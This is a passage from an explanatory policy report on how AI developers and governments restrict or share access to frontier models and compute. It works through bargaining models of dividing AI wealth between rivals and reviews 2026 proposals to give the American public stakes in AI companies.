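A limit should also become less useful as similar models spread. In June, Anthropic predicted that many other developers would have models as capable as Mythos Preview within six to twelve months, or between December 2026 and June 2027. Once attackers can get such a model elsewhere, the same limit protects hardly anyone and mostly holds back defenders. Anthropic said from the start that wider access depended on safeguards, and it released Fable 5 two months later. But Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that,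 when Fable 5 came out, a company representative said there was no clear timeline for opening Mythos 5 to more vetted users. OpenAI will widen access to Astra's cyber functions when it is confident that the model has "the right calibration", which outsiders would struggle to check.

Need explains most of Anthropic's choices. A company whose code runs in thousands of hospitals has a better claim to a model that finds software flaws than one whose code runs in a single shop. This rule favors large companies. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia were all early partners, and all had invested in Anthropic or agreed to, but they would probably have qualified anyway because billions of people use their software. India's absence at the start was a more serious gap.

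Nationality is a poor guide to who needs a model. Under the June order, an American hobbyist could have used Fable 5, but a Canadian engineer who protects a power station could not. Nationality may roughly indicate the risk of spying, but the order treated Canadians and Russians alike. TechSpot could not establish what criteria the administration used for GPT-5.6, so outsiders cannot check whether the 20 or so organisations given access needed it most.

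Profit is a less helpful test, because nearly every developer expects to earn money from its best model. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists the model's prices as $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written. OpenAI sees sales of defensive cyber tools as a critical source of revenue. It says it has also promised $1 billion in subsidised access over six months for community banks, local governments and other defenders. The subsidy makes access depend less on money, but it may also win future customers.

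It matters more whether the withholder profits from the restriction itself. Anthropic lost sales for 18 days because of the June order, so the company's profits cannot explain the order. Developers may gain more from models they keep entirely to themselves. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Zvi Mowshowitz cites an estimate for an internal model by METR, which tests AI models, that AI is speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. If the estimate is roughly right, that benefit could lead a developer to delay releasing even a safe model.

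Outside review is weak in every case. The AI Security Institute, METR and another organisation tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before its release, but they did not decide who could use it. Developers also choose their testers. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic had not given the institute Mythos 5.1 before its launch in September, the first time this had happened with a major model. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* says that similar American organisations did get it. Anthropic gave no explanation, and British officials feared that American developers were turning protectionist, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Anthropic is less likely to be excluding the institute permanently, since it was included again for Mythos 5.2, but a tester that needs a developer's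 permission is in a weak position to criticise that developer.

The government's decisions received even less scrutiny. Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* concludes that the US has no set process for approving frontier models. A court could in theory have examined the June order, but it would have had to act within 18 days.

Preventing harm therefore explains the companies' limits on Mythos and Astra fairly well. It also explains why the government worried about Fable 5, but not why it restricted access by nationality. That choice fits better with a wish to keep a lead or gain leverage. The government may also have been in a hurry and used export controls because they were the quickest legal tool available. The GPT-5.6 limit is hard to judge because so much about it is secret.

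### Withholding the computing power

Another way to keep strong AI from a country is to stop its developers from training any. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent those chips in data centres elsewhere. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop this. It requires operators of large data centres to apply for a licence if they serve companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. It also requires licences for sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the US government sees a higher risk that someone will pass them on.

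The law firm Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "Total Processing Performance", a measure the Commerce Department uses for chips. That is roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a tiny number by leading developers' standards. Officials will decide each application individually. According to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), some operators that already serve Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to get permission.

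The motive of keeping a lead explains this rule much better than it explains the limits on Mythos. The rule depends on where a customer has its headquarters, and it makes only a narrow exception for systems that recommend products or videos. Preventing harm could still be part of the reason, because a chip that trains a translation model can also train a hacking model, and an official in Washington can't easily tell which one a chip in Malaysia is training.

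The new rule may have large effects. The Chinese developer Moonshot rents much of its computing power abroad, and it expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses that access entirely. Its rival Zhipu, also called Z.AI, has already missed its planned date for a new flagship model. The rule is one cause. Another, according to sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, is that American companies have become better at preventing distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers. Moonshot denies that distillation explains the performance of its Kimi K3 model.

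Most of these Chinese models have open weights, so a delay also affects people who have no part in the rivalry. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports an estimate that open models were three to six months behind the frontier in September, and suggests the gap for Chinese models could grow to nine months. On one widely used index, Fable 5.2 scores 65 and the best Chinese model scores 47. A bigger gap would increase American leverage, because a country's bargaining position depends on its best alternative. It would also leave a hospital in Kenya or Brazil with a worse free model.

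The delay may be temporary. Zhipu and DeepSeek are working with the Chinese company Huawei on systems that use Huawei's chips. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that 2027 is a critical year for finding out whether such chips can sustain long training runs. If they can, the United States will have lost a market for its chips and some of its influence over Chinese developers.

### Why states also spread AI abroad

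The same governments have good reasons to export AI. Foreign customers help pay for training. Allies with good AI can defend themselves better and share the cost of a common defence. Exports also make buyers dependent on the supplier's technology. Once a ministry has built its tax software around one company's model and trained its staff to use it, changing supplier may take years.

The United States pursues all of these. In July 2025 President Trump signed an order to promote exports of complete AI packages (chips, data centres, models and applications) with help from federal lenders. The United States also leads Pax Silica, an alliance to secure supplies of chips and critical minerals, whose members include Japan, South Korea, Britain and Israel. India joined in February 2026. The EU and several European governments signed in late June, while the order against Anthropic was still in force.

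Such exports share the use of AI but leave most of the income and control with the exporter. They also make withholding more powerful, because only countries that depend on the supplier fear a cut-off. But a supplier that cuts countries off will find it harder to sell to new ones. A.J. Bhadelia of the Canadian developer Cohere told Axios that governments are deciding to work with American systems where they can and "build around" what they can't. That is roughly what the earlier calculation predicts. A country might accept an American model for tourism websites, where a cut-off would be a nuisance, but want its own for hospitals.

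Chinese developers offer open-weight models that foreigners can keep using after a quarrel with Beijing. American export packages usually don't include such models. Moonshot released three major Kimi models between July 2025 and July 2026, and CNBC reports that the last, K3, largely caught up with Fable and GPT-5.6 on release. David Sacks, the White House's former chief AI adviser, called this "concerning" and warned that other countries would not follow American rules if the United States slowed itself down.

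Developers have commercial reasons to open their weights even without a government plan. But open releases also suit the Chinese state while its companies are short of chips, because foreign users run the models on their own hardware. They give countries that fear being cut off by the United States an alternative, and foreign engineers who build on a Chinese model may later buy Chinese chips or cloud services. A downloaded model can still contain faults or political bias that its users don't notice, and nobody can be sure that the next version will also be open.

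### Sharing the benefits between countries

Exports mainly serve countries that can pay. In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Claire Dennis and colleagues (2025) describe three broad ways the benefits could reach other countries. Richer countries and companies could share the resources for building AI (such as computing power and data), give access to finished systems, or share the money that AI earns.

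Their paper also identifies three motives for sharing. Sharing could support economic growth and development in poorer countries, help countries decide for themselves how to develop and use technology, and serve the giver's foreign policy, for instance by persuading other countries to cooperate on rules for AI.

These motives can favour different options. Suppose a rich country has $100 million to spend on a poorer one. A discounted subscription to its best model might help the most people in the first year, and the rich country could withdraw it later. Building a small data centre and training local engineers would help fewer people at first but leave the recipient less dependent. A cash transfer would let the recipient decide how to spend it but would bring the giver no new customers for its technology. A giver that mainly wants influence will tend to choose the subscription, even when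 the recipient would prefer the data centre.

A free model is of little use to a clinic that lacks reliable electricity or an internet connection, or that works in a language the model handles badly. Shared computing power and open weights can spread dangerous capabilities, which is why developers say they restrict models such as Mythos. Companies will resist giving away what they could sell, and taxpayers may object to paying for foreigners' AI while they worry about their own jobs. Offering access to safe, ordinary models avoids most of the security problem, so it is the easiest option to start with, but it transfers the least control.

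Countries without frontier models could instead accept common safety rules in return for dependable access to those models. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is a partial precedent. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, and in return the treaty recognised their right to peaceful nuclear technology and committed its members to help share it. The two sides have argued ever since about whether the nuclear powers kept their part of the bargain.

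An AI version would be harder to enforce, because a supplier can switch off a model much faster than it can take back a reactor. To make its promise credible, the supplier could agree to cut off access only for listed reasons, to give notice except in an emergency, and to let an outside body review each decision. Partners could also keep a copy of an older model in case they lost access. The United States would lose some of its freedom to act as it did on 12 June, when its order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. and took effect immediately.

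## When sharing serves the interests of the powerful

A supplier will give up that freedom only if it gets something in return. Companies and governments that might lose the race to build the most advanced AI could gain a lot from a deal, signed in advance, that guarantees them a share of whatever the winner earns. The smallest share they would accept depends on how likely they are to win and how much they would value more wealth once they were already rich.

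### A contest or an agreed share

Suppose two actors are racing to build AI that will raise their combined wealth to 1,000. The winner takes 999 and the loser keeps 1. They could instead agree beforehand to split the 1,000 in fixed proportions, whoever wins.

An actor that values every unit equally will accept a share only if it is at least as large as what the actor would get on average from a contest. If the actor has a 50% chance of winning 999 units and a 50% chance of losing and getting 1, that average is 0.5 × 999 + 0.5 × 1 = 500, so it wants at least 50% of the 1,000 units.

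Most people have diminishing returns to wealth, meaning that an extra dollar matters less the more they have. Economists often represent this with logarithmic utility, under which every tenfold gain is worth the same, so going from 1 to 10 matters as much as going from 100 to 1,000. Winning the contest is worth almost exactly three tenfold gains, and a 50% chance of winning is worth half that, or 1.5 tenfold gains. A guaranteed holding of 10^1.5, or about 31.6, is worth the same, so this actor would accept any guaranteed share above about 3.2%. With a chance p of winning, it would accept any guaranteed holding above roughly 10^(3p).

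| Chance of winning | Smallest share accepted if every tenfold gain is worth the same | Smallest share accepted if every unit is worth the same |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.14% | 5% |
| 50% | 3.2% | 50% |
| 70% | 13% | 70% |
| 95% | 71% | 95% |

Two evenly matched actors with logarithmic utility together need only 6.3% of the resources to prefer a deal to a contest, so both would accept almost any split, including an equal one. If one has a 95% chance of winning, it needs at least 71%. The other would accept far less than the remaining 29%, so they can still reach a deal, but not an equal one. Agreement is therefore easiest before anyone knows who will lead. If both actors instead value every unit of resources equally, their minimum shares add up to 100% whatever the odds, so neither gains from a deal unless the contest itself uses up resources or is dangerous.

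In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) describe the present uncertainty about who will build advanced AI as a partial veil of ignorance, after John Rawls's idea of people choosing rules without knowing their own place in society. Under this uncertainty, most actors would benefit from a scheme that works like insurance by redistributing some of the gains. Bostrom and his coauthors also think power has diminishing returns for typical people, most of whom would rather be certain of power over their own life than have a 10% chance of power over ten lives and a 90% chance of none. But people who rise to the top of AI companies and governments may want power much more than most people do.

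The two sides also have to agree roughly on their odds of winning. *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (Tomasik, 2013) suggests that disagreement about who would win is one reason why people and animals fight when they could divide the prize. If both actors think they have a 70% chance of winning and value every unit equally, each will accept no less than 70% of the prize, so their demands total 140% and they cannot agree. With logarithmic utility, their minimum demands total only about 25%, so diminishing returns make a deal possible even when both sides are quite overconfident.

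### Drexler's Paretotopia

The engineer Eric Drexler argues that AI could create so much wealth that fighting over it would make little sense. In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Drexler (2018) uses "Paretotopia" for outcomes in which everyone gains a great deal. The word combines "utopia" with the name of the economist Vilfredo Pareto. A change is a Pareto improvement if it makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off.

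Even a very unequal division can make two countries far richer if their total resources grow enough. Suppose each country starts with half of a total of 1 unit. If the total grows a thousandfold and one country takes 90% of it, the other still rises from 0.5 to 100. If the total grows by only 50%, the same division leaves the other country with 0.15, less than it started with.

With logarithmic utility, going from half of the total to 90% adds the same utility however large the total is. Growth reduces greed because it increases what a greedy country could lose. Suppose each country can accept half of the total after growth or try to take 90% of it, and a failed attempt leaves it with what it started with, half of the original total. The attempt is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 41% with 50% growth, or above 92% with thousandfold growth.

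Drexler's later article, also called *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, points out that real people may care even less about the extra wealth than logarithmic utility implies. Someone who lives on $100,000 a year would probably care much more about doubling that income than about receiving $200 million instead of $100 million.

The argument works only if leaders expect enormous growth soon. The world economy has typically grown by about 3.5% a year, and at that rate a thousandfold increase takes 200 years. Drexler accepted in 2018 that serious policy discussions did not consider growth on this scale. He suggested that unofficial talks could prepare draft agreements, which governments would take up once events had discredited their old assumptions. But by the time governments have seen enough from AI to expect such growth, they may also have seen who is ahead, and the leader will then want much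 more than half.

### Buying a share in every contender

Investors can get an agreed share without a treaty by owning part of every company that might win. If two rival companies swap 10% of their shares before the race in the first example, the loser ends up with about 100 and the winner with 900. With logarithmic utility and even odds, that prospect is worth as much to each company as a guaranteed 300, compared with 31.6 without the swap. Competition authorities might well object, because companies that own parts of each other have less reason to compete.

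In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes a much broader version. One or more companies would develop AGI and let people and governments worldwide buy shares, including governments that are rivals of the host country. The host would regulate safety but promise not to seize the companies. Bostrom considers this close to the present situation, and Anthropic has since moved closer to it by listing its shares. He offers the model for comparison with others, without very high conviction.

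The proposal is meant to appeal to people who already have power. Company leaders keep their businesses, and wealthy people everywhere gain a personal reason to oppose expropriation. A rival government with a large stake would receive part of the winner's profits, so it might race less desperately. Bostrom expects only a marginal effect at present. The company's host government might stop it from selling its best models abroad, which would leave foreign shareholders with the money but not the technology. A Canadian with shares in Anthropic would have been in that position during the June shutdown.

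Foreign investors would also need protection against a host that breaks its word. Bostrom suggests treaties, data centres in several countries, and even a shared off switch. For example, nine countries could each hold a key and regularly send a signal to the data centres, which would stop working if fewer than four signals arrived. Any six countries, but no fewer, could halt the company by withholding their signals. A host with strong security services may be unwilling to accept such a device.

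Bostrom compares his open investment model with an American government project using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. He estimates the coefficient for share ownership worldwide at 0.90 to 0.92. A project owned equally by all Americans and nobody else would score about 0.96, because it would exclude 95.8% of the world's people. Open investment is therefore more equal on this measure but still extremely unequal, and Bostrom acknowledges that people in poorer countries would have very little influence. Charities, religious organisations or governments could buy shares for them if someone provided the money.

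The comparison also assumes that votes are proportional to shares of the profits, but Bostrom's own example allows the two to differ. He describes three classes of shares, with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes per share. If founders held 1% of all shares, all in the top class, and everyone else held shares in the lowest class, the founders would have 91% of the votes. Bostrom says the numbers are only illustrative and that both profits and votes should ideally be spread widely.

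Bostrom's positions on tax are also in tension. He counts on taxes to give some of the profits to people who own no shares, but he wants governments to promise not to impose confiscatory taxes on the company. A promise strong enough to reassure a foreign investor could prevent voters from redistributing a fortune that turned out far larger than expected.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* favours a single international project with a monopoly on developing AGI, partly to stop the leading country from becoming a dictatorship. Its model is Intelsat, a satellite organisation in which member countries held shares and votes roughly in proportion to their investment and use of the system. Such shares would give governments more direct control than shares bought on a stock market. But the Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat and built its own system, and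 a monopoly on AGI would have to include the countries most likely to do the same.

### How an equal deal can become unequal

Two countries might avoid a race by building one AI system to act for both. The simplest arrangement would give each country's interests equal weight in every decision. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) proved that fixed weights of this kind can be inefficient if the two sides have different beliefs about the future, meaning that a different policy could make one side expect a better result without making the other expect a worse one.

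Critch illustrates this with Alice and Bob, whose robot will divide a cake. Each values half the cake at 20 and the whole cake at 30. Alice thinks the cake has a 90% chance of looking red to the robot and a 10% chance of looking green. Bob believes the opposite. If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it sees red and to Bob when it sees green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer the second policy, which is effectively a bet on the colour.

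More generally, an efficient system judges each side's prospects by that side's own beliefs and adjusts the weights as evidence comes in:

a side's current weight ∝ its starting weight × the probability it gave to what the system has since observed

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the robot sees red, Alice's side of the calculation is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Alice now has 90% of the weight. Giving her the whole cake scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, while splitting it scores 20, so she gets all of it.

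The weights can change a lot when a system runs for years. Suppose two governments start with equal weights, and each month one gives a 60% probability to what then happens while the other gives it 40%. After five months the better forecaster has 88% of the weight, and after ten it has 98%. If both have logarithmic utility and the system is dividing wealth between them, their shares are equal to their weights, so within a year one government would get almost all the wealth under terms both had agreed to.

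This is efficient only according to what each side believed when it signed. If Alice was right about the colours, Bob's true average was 0.1 × 30 = 3, far below the 20 he would have got from an equal split. Developers and rich governments will probably forecast AI progress better than the public or a poor country, because they see unreleased models and can pay for more research. An efficient system would then tend to shift weight towards those who already have the most influence.

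The weaker side could protect itself somewhat by insisting on seeing the stronger side's evidence before signing, since the weights never move if both sides hold the same beliefs. Critch suggests that one side might give up some of its starting weight in exchange for such information. They could also agree that neither side's weight will ever fall below, say, 30%. Each would lose some of what it expected to win from the bet, but that may be worthwhile for a side that suspects the other knows more.

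Critch's proof assumes that each side knows what the other believes and still disagrees, which is rare in real negotiations. Each side might also lie about its beliefs to get better terms. An efficient deal can still be unfair or unacceptable, since a system that served only one side would also count as efficient. Each side will compare the deal with what it could get by walking away.

### Status, power and aims without limit

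Diminishing returns give an actor much less reason to share if she wants to be ahead of others. Someone who cares only about her share of the total gains nothing when the total grows a thousandfold. She will demand 50% if she has a 50% chance of winning and 95% if she has a 95% chance, just like the actor that values every unit equally. Rulers who fear removal also have reason to care about relative power, and households in Maresca's model have reason to care about relative wealth because it determines who gets AI labour.

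Drexler answers that sharing can leave people's relative rank intact. Billionaires would stay on top and build starships, while the poorest would have only orbital spacecraft. This could persuade people who want to remain the richest, but such sharing would raise everyone's living standards without making wealth or influence more equal. The later *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* concedes that the desire for power over others "remains problematic". It also claims that countries with unequal resources could still be secure if they had good enough defences, but leaves the details for further work. Drexler's argument is therefore quite persuasive about income but much weaker about control.

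For some aims, more is always useful. A person may want comfort, good health and then as many monuments to her religion as possible. Once she has the first two, she spends any further resources on monuments, and each unit may be worth as much to her as the last. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* warns that mutually beneficial trade is much less likely between groups with such aims. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* argues that people who bargain before they are rich may be satisfied with a deal that secures their limited wants, but that people who bargain afterwards have already met those wants and will fight over the rest.

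Returns to resources can even increase. Tomasik imagines someone who thinks the value of a happy brain rises with the square of its size. This person would prefer a 50% chance of getting all the matter in the universe to a guaranteed half, and would give up that chance only for a guaranteed share of at least 71%. Tomasik thinks such preferences are rare. A government might reason similarly if it believed that a narrow majority of the world's computing power would let it dominate everyone else.

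Actors with unlimited aims can still make deals if they want different things. In one of Forethought's examples, most people want a pleasant future in the Milky Way, while a minority wants to create as much happiness as possible anywhere. If the minority takes the other galaxies, both groups get nearly everything they want. Two groups that want to fill the same galaxies with temples to different gods have much less to trade, even though their aims look more alike.

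### People with nothing to bargain with

A deal between possible winners leaves out everyone who has no chance of winning. In the first example, such an actor would accept the 1 unit it would keep anyway, so nobody has to offer it more unless it can cause trouble, for instance through unrest. Tomasik accepts that compromises like this give more to those with more power, and sees no way to avoid it.

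Moral motives could lead powerful actors to share in some cases where self-interest does not, because the very rich can help others at almost no cost to themselves. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that 5% of world output could give every person $40,000 a year if the economy grew 50- to 75-fold. They argue that in a world that rich, whether the rich give anything matters more than whether they give 1% or 10%. They also argue that, in fairness, a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI should share its benefits, because she would share the risk of a disaster caused by advanced AI. A developer can ignore this argument because the girl cannot stop the project, but anyone who claims to be building AI for humanity would find it hard to reject openly.

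Bostrom argues that if one slightly generous person owned 1,000 galaxies and gave away 0.1% of them, everyone alive today could have ten solar systems. He admits that such a distant prospect may not reassure anyone now, and that generous people might behave differently after such a great change. The owner would still decide whether to give anything away.

A group of moderately generous people may give more than one such person with the same total wealth, even if each cares mainly about herself. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* considers goods that many people want for moral reasons, such as an end to poverty in distant countries. Suppose a society has a million units of wealth, and everyone values a unit spent on ending poverty at a thousandth of a unit spent on herself. If a million people own one unit each, nobody will give hers away alone. But if they all agree to contribute,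 each gives up one unit and gets a benefit she values at 1,000 units. A single owner of all the wealth would have to give up a million units for the same benefit, so she keeps her money. With these numbers, everyone gains from the agreement only if more than 1,000 people share the wealth equally. Forethought tentatively concludes that spreading power fairly widely would allow more gains of this sort.

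### Keeping the bargain once someone is ahead

An equal split agreed at the start becomes a bad deal for whoever later takes the lead. In the first example, a leader with a 95% chance of winning wants at least a 71% share, so it would rather return to the contest than accept the promised 50%. This can happen without anyone openly breaking a promise, as when OpenAI renegotiated its commitments on profits.

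Forethought expects that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could help by making contracts that nobody could break. But these contracts may become possible only after one side has built the superintelligence and no longer needs a deal. They could also make threats more credible. Someone who could bind herself to do something terrible unless others paid her would gain bargaining power without offering anyone a benefit.

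A danger that both sides share gives the leader a reason to keep its promise. Suppose that returning to the contest brings a 10% risk of an accident that leaves both sides with 1. For a leader with logarithmic utility, this risk lowers the smallest acceptable share from 71% to 37%, so the promised 50% is now better than racing. Any risk above about 5% is enough to make it better, and an even smaller risk might be enough if the accident would kill everyone. Similarly, in Bova, Müller and Harack's model of the windfall clause, firms joined more often when the race was more dangerous.

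Bostrom similarly thinks that even great powers might step back and rely on a shared project if racing were clearly very dangerous. But the leader has to believe in the danger. A leader that puts the risk at 1% would still go back to racing, and one that values every unit equally would do so unless it put the risk above about 47%.

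## Offers to give the public a share of AI wealth

A leader that has pulled ahead can abandon a bargain with the public more easily than a bargain with a rival, because the public has less to threaten it with. Ruling elites in nineteenth-century Europe had a related problem when they offered the poor money to prevent unrest, because the poor had good reason to expect the payments to stop soon. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, argue that elites therefore gave up some of their power by extending the vote. In 2026, AI companies and politicians made several offers to give Americans a share of AI wealth, but most would share income without sharing control.

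### Why elites gave votes as well as money

In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, a rich minority governs a poor majority. The majority could always overthrow the rich, but a revolution would destroy part of the country's wealth, and in most years it would destroy so much that nobody attempts one. Occasionally, for instance after a lost war or during a slump, a revolution would do less damage, and the rich have to respond. They can tax themselves and hand out the money while the danger lasts, or they can extend the vote, which lets the majority set taxes from then on.

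Suppose average income is 100, with the poorest nine-tenths of people earning 50 each and the richest tenth earning 550 each. People can again switch to untaxed work, which limits the tax rate anyone can impose to 40%. A poor person then pays 20 in tax, gets back 40 as an equal share of the revenue, and ends up with 70. A revolution during a crisis would leave each poor person with 60 a year and the rich with nothing.

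During a crisis the elite can offer the poor 70, which is more than the 60 they would get by revolting. But the elite will stop paying once the danger passes, leaving the poor with 50 again. If a crisis comes in one year out of five, and people value each year's income 10% less than the previous year's, the offer is worth a steady 55.6 a year, so the poor would revolt. To prevent this, the elite gives them the vote, which is worth 70 a year to them and still leaves each rich person with 370.

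If crises come in three years out of five, the offer is worth 62.8 and the poor accept it without getting the vote. In this example, they accept once crises come in more than 44% of years. A majority that can threaten the elite almost constantly may therefore get money but no political power. Acemoglu and Robinson think this explains why Germany, which had Europe's largest left-wing party and an early welfare state, became a full democracy only in 1919. They later published a correction to the article (Acemoglu and Robinson 2018), which anyone using the formal results should also read.

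Their best historical evidence is politicians' statements and the timing of reforms. Earl Grey, the British prime minister who introduced the 1832 reform, told parliament, "I am reforming to preserve, not to overthrow". Riots in London's Hyde Park preceded the 1867 reform, which raised the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.52 million. Sweden and Germany became full democracies amid the turmoil at the end of the First World War. Redistribution followed in Britain, where taxes rose from about 8% of national product in 1867 to nearly 19% in 1927.

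Acemoglu and Robinson doubt that elites extended the vote because they came to believe in equality, since Enlightenment ideas had spread across Europe long before Sweden and Germany acted on them. They also doubt that parties were mainly looking for new voters. The British Conservatives who passed the 1867 reform increased the electorate by 145% in the towns, where they were weak, and by only 45% in the countryside, where they were strong, and they lost the next election.

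In *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?*, Lizzeri and Persico (2004) explain why elites might extend the vote even without a threat of revolution. When few people can vote, politicians win by doing favours for the voters who might switch sides, and the rest of the elite gets little. When the electorate grows, favours become too expensive, so politicians compete by offering things that benefit everyone, such as clean water. Much of the elite wanted these too, because life expectancy in large provincial cities was only 29 in the 1830s and cholera spread from poor districts to rich ones.

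British spending fits this account quite well. Welfare spending fell from 2% of the economy in 1820 to less than 1% for most of the rest of the century, which is hard to explain if the vote was mainly a way to promise the poor more money. Local government's share of public spending rose from 17% in 1790 to 41% in 1890, and much of the increase paid for sewers, water and roads. Lizzeri and Persico accept that fear of revolution may also have played a part. Their explanation seems to fit Britain in 1832 better, while Acemoglu and Robinson's seems to fit Germany and Sweden after the war better.

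Governments have also calmed unrest by giving people assets. Fearing communism, South Korea redistributed half of its farmland in 1949, and Taiwan redistributed almost a quarter between 1949 and 1953. Neither became a democracy until much later. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that land let poor families build wealth, which made later unrest weaker. It is also much harder for a government to take back a farm than to stop a payment.

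Americans can already vote, and discontent with AI is far from revolution. An elite can offer the public three things worth comparing: a payment, an asset, and a say in later decisions.

### The offers of 2026

In April, OpenAI published a set of policy ideas that included a public wealth fund, which holds assets for all citizens and pays the returns to them or to the state. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls the ideas "intentionally early and exploratory". By June, the company had received more than 400 responses and was choosing people to receive research grants of up to $100,000.

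In June Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill for a much larger fund. According to his Senate office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, the biggest AI companies would pay a one-time 50% tax in their own stock. Fortune (2026) puts the threshold for the tax at $200 million in annual sales. A seven-member commission would use the shares' voting rights to block decisions that hurt the public. The president would nominate its members from a bipartisan list from Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. Sanders also writes in an opinion article, *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, that the government would have equal representation on each company's board.

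Fortune (2026) reported that Sanders and Altman had recently met to discuss public ownership. In July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI might give the government a 5% stake. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* describes the talks as very preliminary and says OpenAI wanted other developers to hand over similar stakes.

President Trump has supported the general idea without settling on a plan. In early June, *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026) reported that Trump would meet AI companies to discuss giving Americans equity, but that no legal mechanism existed. Hale (2026) used the quotation "It would make 'em rich" in a headline later that month. Tom's Hardware reports that Vice President JD Vance also said Trump supports giving the American people a stake.

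In its June economic policy framework, Anthropic (2026) recommends investment accounts for all working-age adults, starting with young people and workers in jobs that AI is most likely to replace. The accounts could hold shares in AI companies. In October, Anthropic pledged 5% of its own shares to a fund. A day later, Elon Musk promised to give every American child one share in SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI.

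| Offer | What the public would get | Votes | Who could end or change it | Position by the end of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's public wealth fund | No fixed amount | Left open | Congress, if it created the fund | An idea for discussion |
| Altman's 5% stake | $62.5 billion at OpenAI's November valuation | Not settled | The government, which might sell | No agreement reported |
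| Sanders's bill | Half of the largest AI companies and about $1,000 a year each | Half of the votes | Congress | Introduced, and lapses in January unless passed |
| Trump's public stake | No fixed amount | Not settled | Unclear | No settled plan |
| Anthropic's investment accounts | Savings that could include AI shares | Not settled | Congress, for future deposits | A policy proposal |
| Anthropic's fund | Gifts from 5% of Anthropic's shares | None | Anthropic | Pledged, subject to stockholders' approval |
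| Musk's SpaceX shares | One share per child, worth about $150 in October | Negligible | Musk, until he hands them over | Promised for 2027 |

Only Sanders's bill would give the public's representatives enough votes to change what AI companies do. It is unlikely to become law, even though Democrats will control Congress from January, because Sanders would have to reintroduce it and Trump could veto it.

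Anthropic keeps the most control over its gift. Sultan and Shah report in *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new public benefit fund* that the fund would be a company that Anthropic wholly owns. It would get another 2% of the shares for every 50% rise in Anthropic's value above an undisclosed baseline, but only if the board agreed. If each rise builds on the last, a fivefold increase in value would bring the fund's stake to about 13%. Business Standard's *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to new 'public benefit' fund* (2026) reports that the fund might make large donations to nonprofits or pay "specific populations" directly. Anthropic would choose which ones. Musk replied that Anthropic should give the shares directly to the public, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*.

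### What a share would be worth

When Altman's offer became public, OpenAI's latest valuation was $852 billion, so a 5% stake was worth $42.6 billion, or about $125 for each of roughly 340 million US residents. By November, investors valued OpenAI at about $1.25 trillion, according to Arab48's *تمويل جديد لـ"أوبن إيه آي" بقيمة 11 مليار دولار* (2026). At that valuation, the stake would be worth $62.5 billion, or about $184 per resident.

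These are one-off amounts. If the government kept the shares and paid out 5% of their value each year, each person would get about $9 a year. Adding 5% of Anthropic, at a company valuation of $1.5 trillion, would bring the annual payment to about $20. That wouldn't replace anyone's wages, although it could grow if the companies did.

Sanders's office values his fund at $7 trillion and expects it to pay out 5% a year, which is $350 billion, or just over $1,000 per person. The fund would hold half of the companies' stock, so the companies would have to be worth $14 trillion in total. OpenAI and Anthropic are together worth about $2.75 trillion even at their November valuations, and a 5% payout on half of that would give each person only about $200 a year. Most of the money would therefore have to come from other companies. Large companies with both AI and other businesses would have to separate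 the two, so the fund's size would depend heavily on which parts counted as AI.

The payment also requires cash. Companies normally pay the same dividend on every share of the same type, so $350 billion for the public would mean another $350 billion for the other owners. Anthropic's revenue is running at about $68 billion a year. The fund could sell 5% of its shares each year instead, but after ten years its 50% stake would shrink to about 30%, and the public would lose much of its voting power.

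The government's stake in the chip maker Intel shows how unreliable such wealth can be. The government paid $8.9 billion for 9.9% of the company in August 2025. The stake's value rose as high as $61 billion, then fell to roughly $41 billion after a few weeks of heavy selling, according to Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies*. The investment is still very profitable, but the fall amounted to almost $60 for each US resident.

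Sanders's office says the companies, not the federal government, would bear the losses if their value fell. The government would get the shares through a tax, so it wouldn't lose any money it had paid in. But if share prices halved, a 5% payout would drop from about $1,000 to $500, and people who relied on it would feel the loss.

### Objections to taking half

One policy analyst called the idea behind Sanders's bill "nutty", and critics quoted by Columbia Gorge News say the bill would put American AI companies at a disadvantage and drive them abroad.

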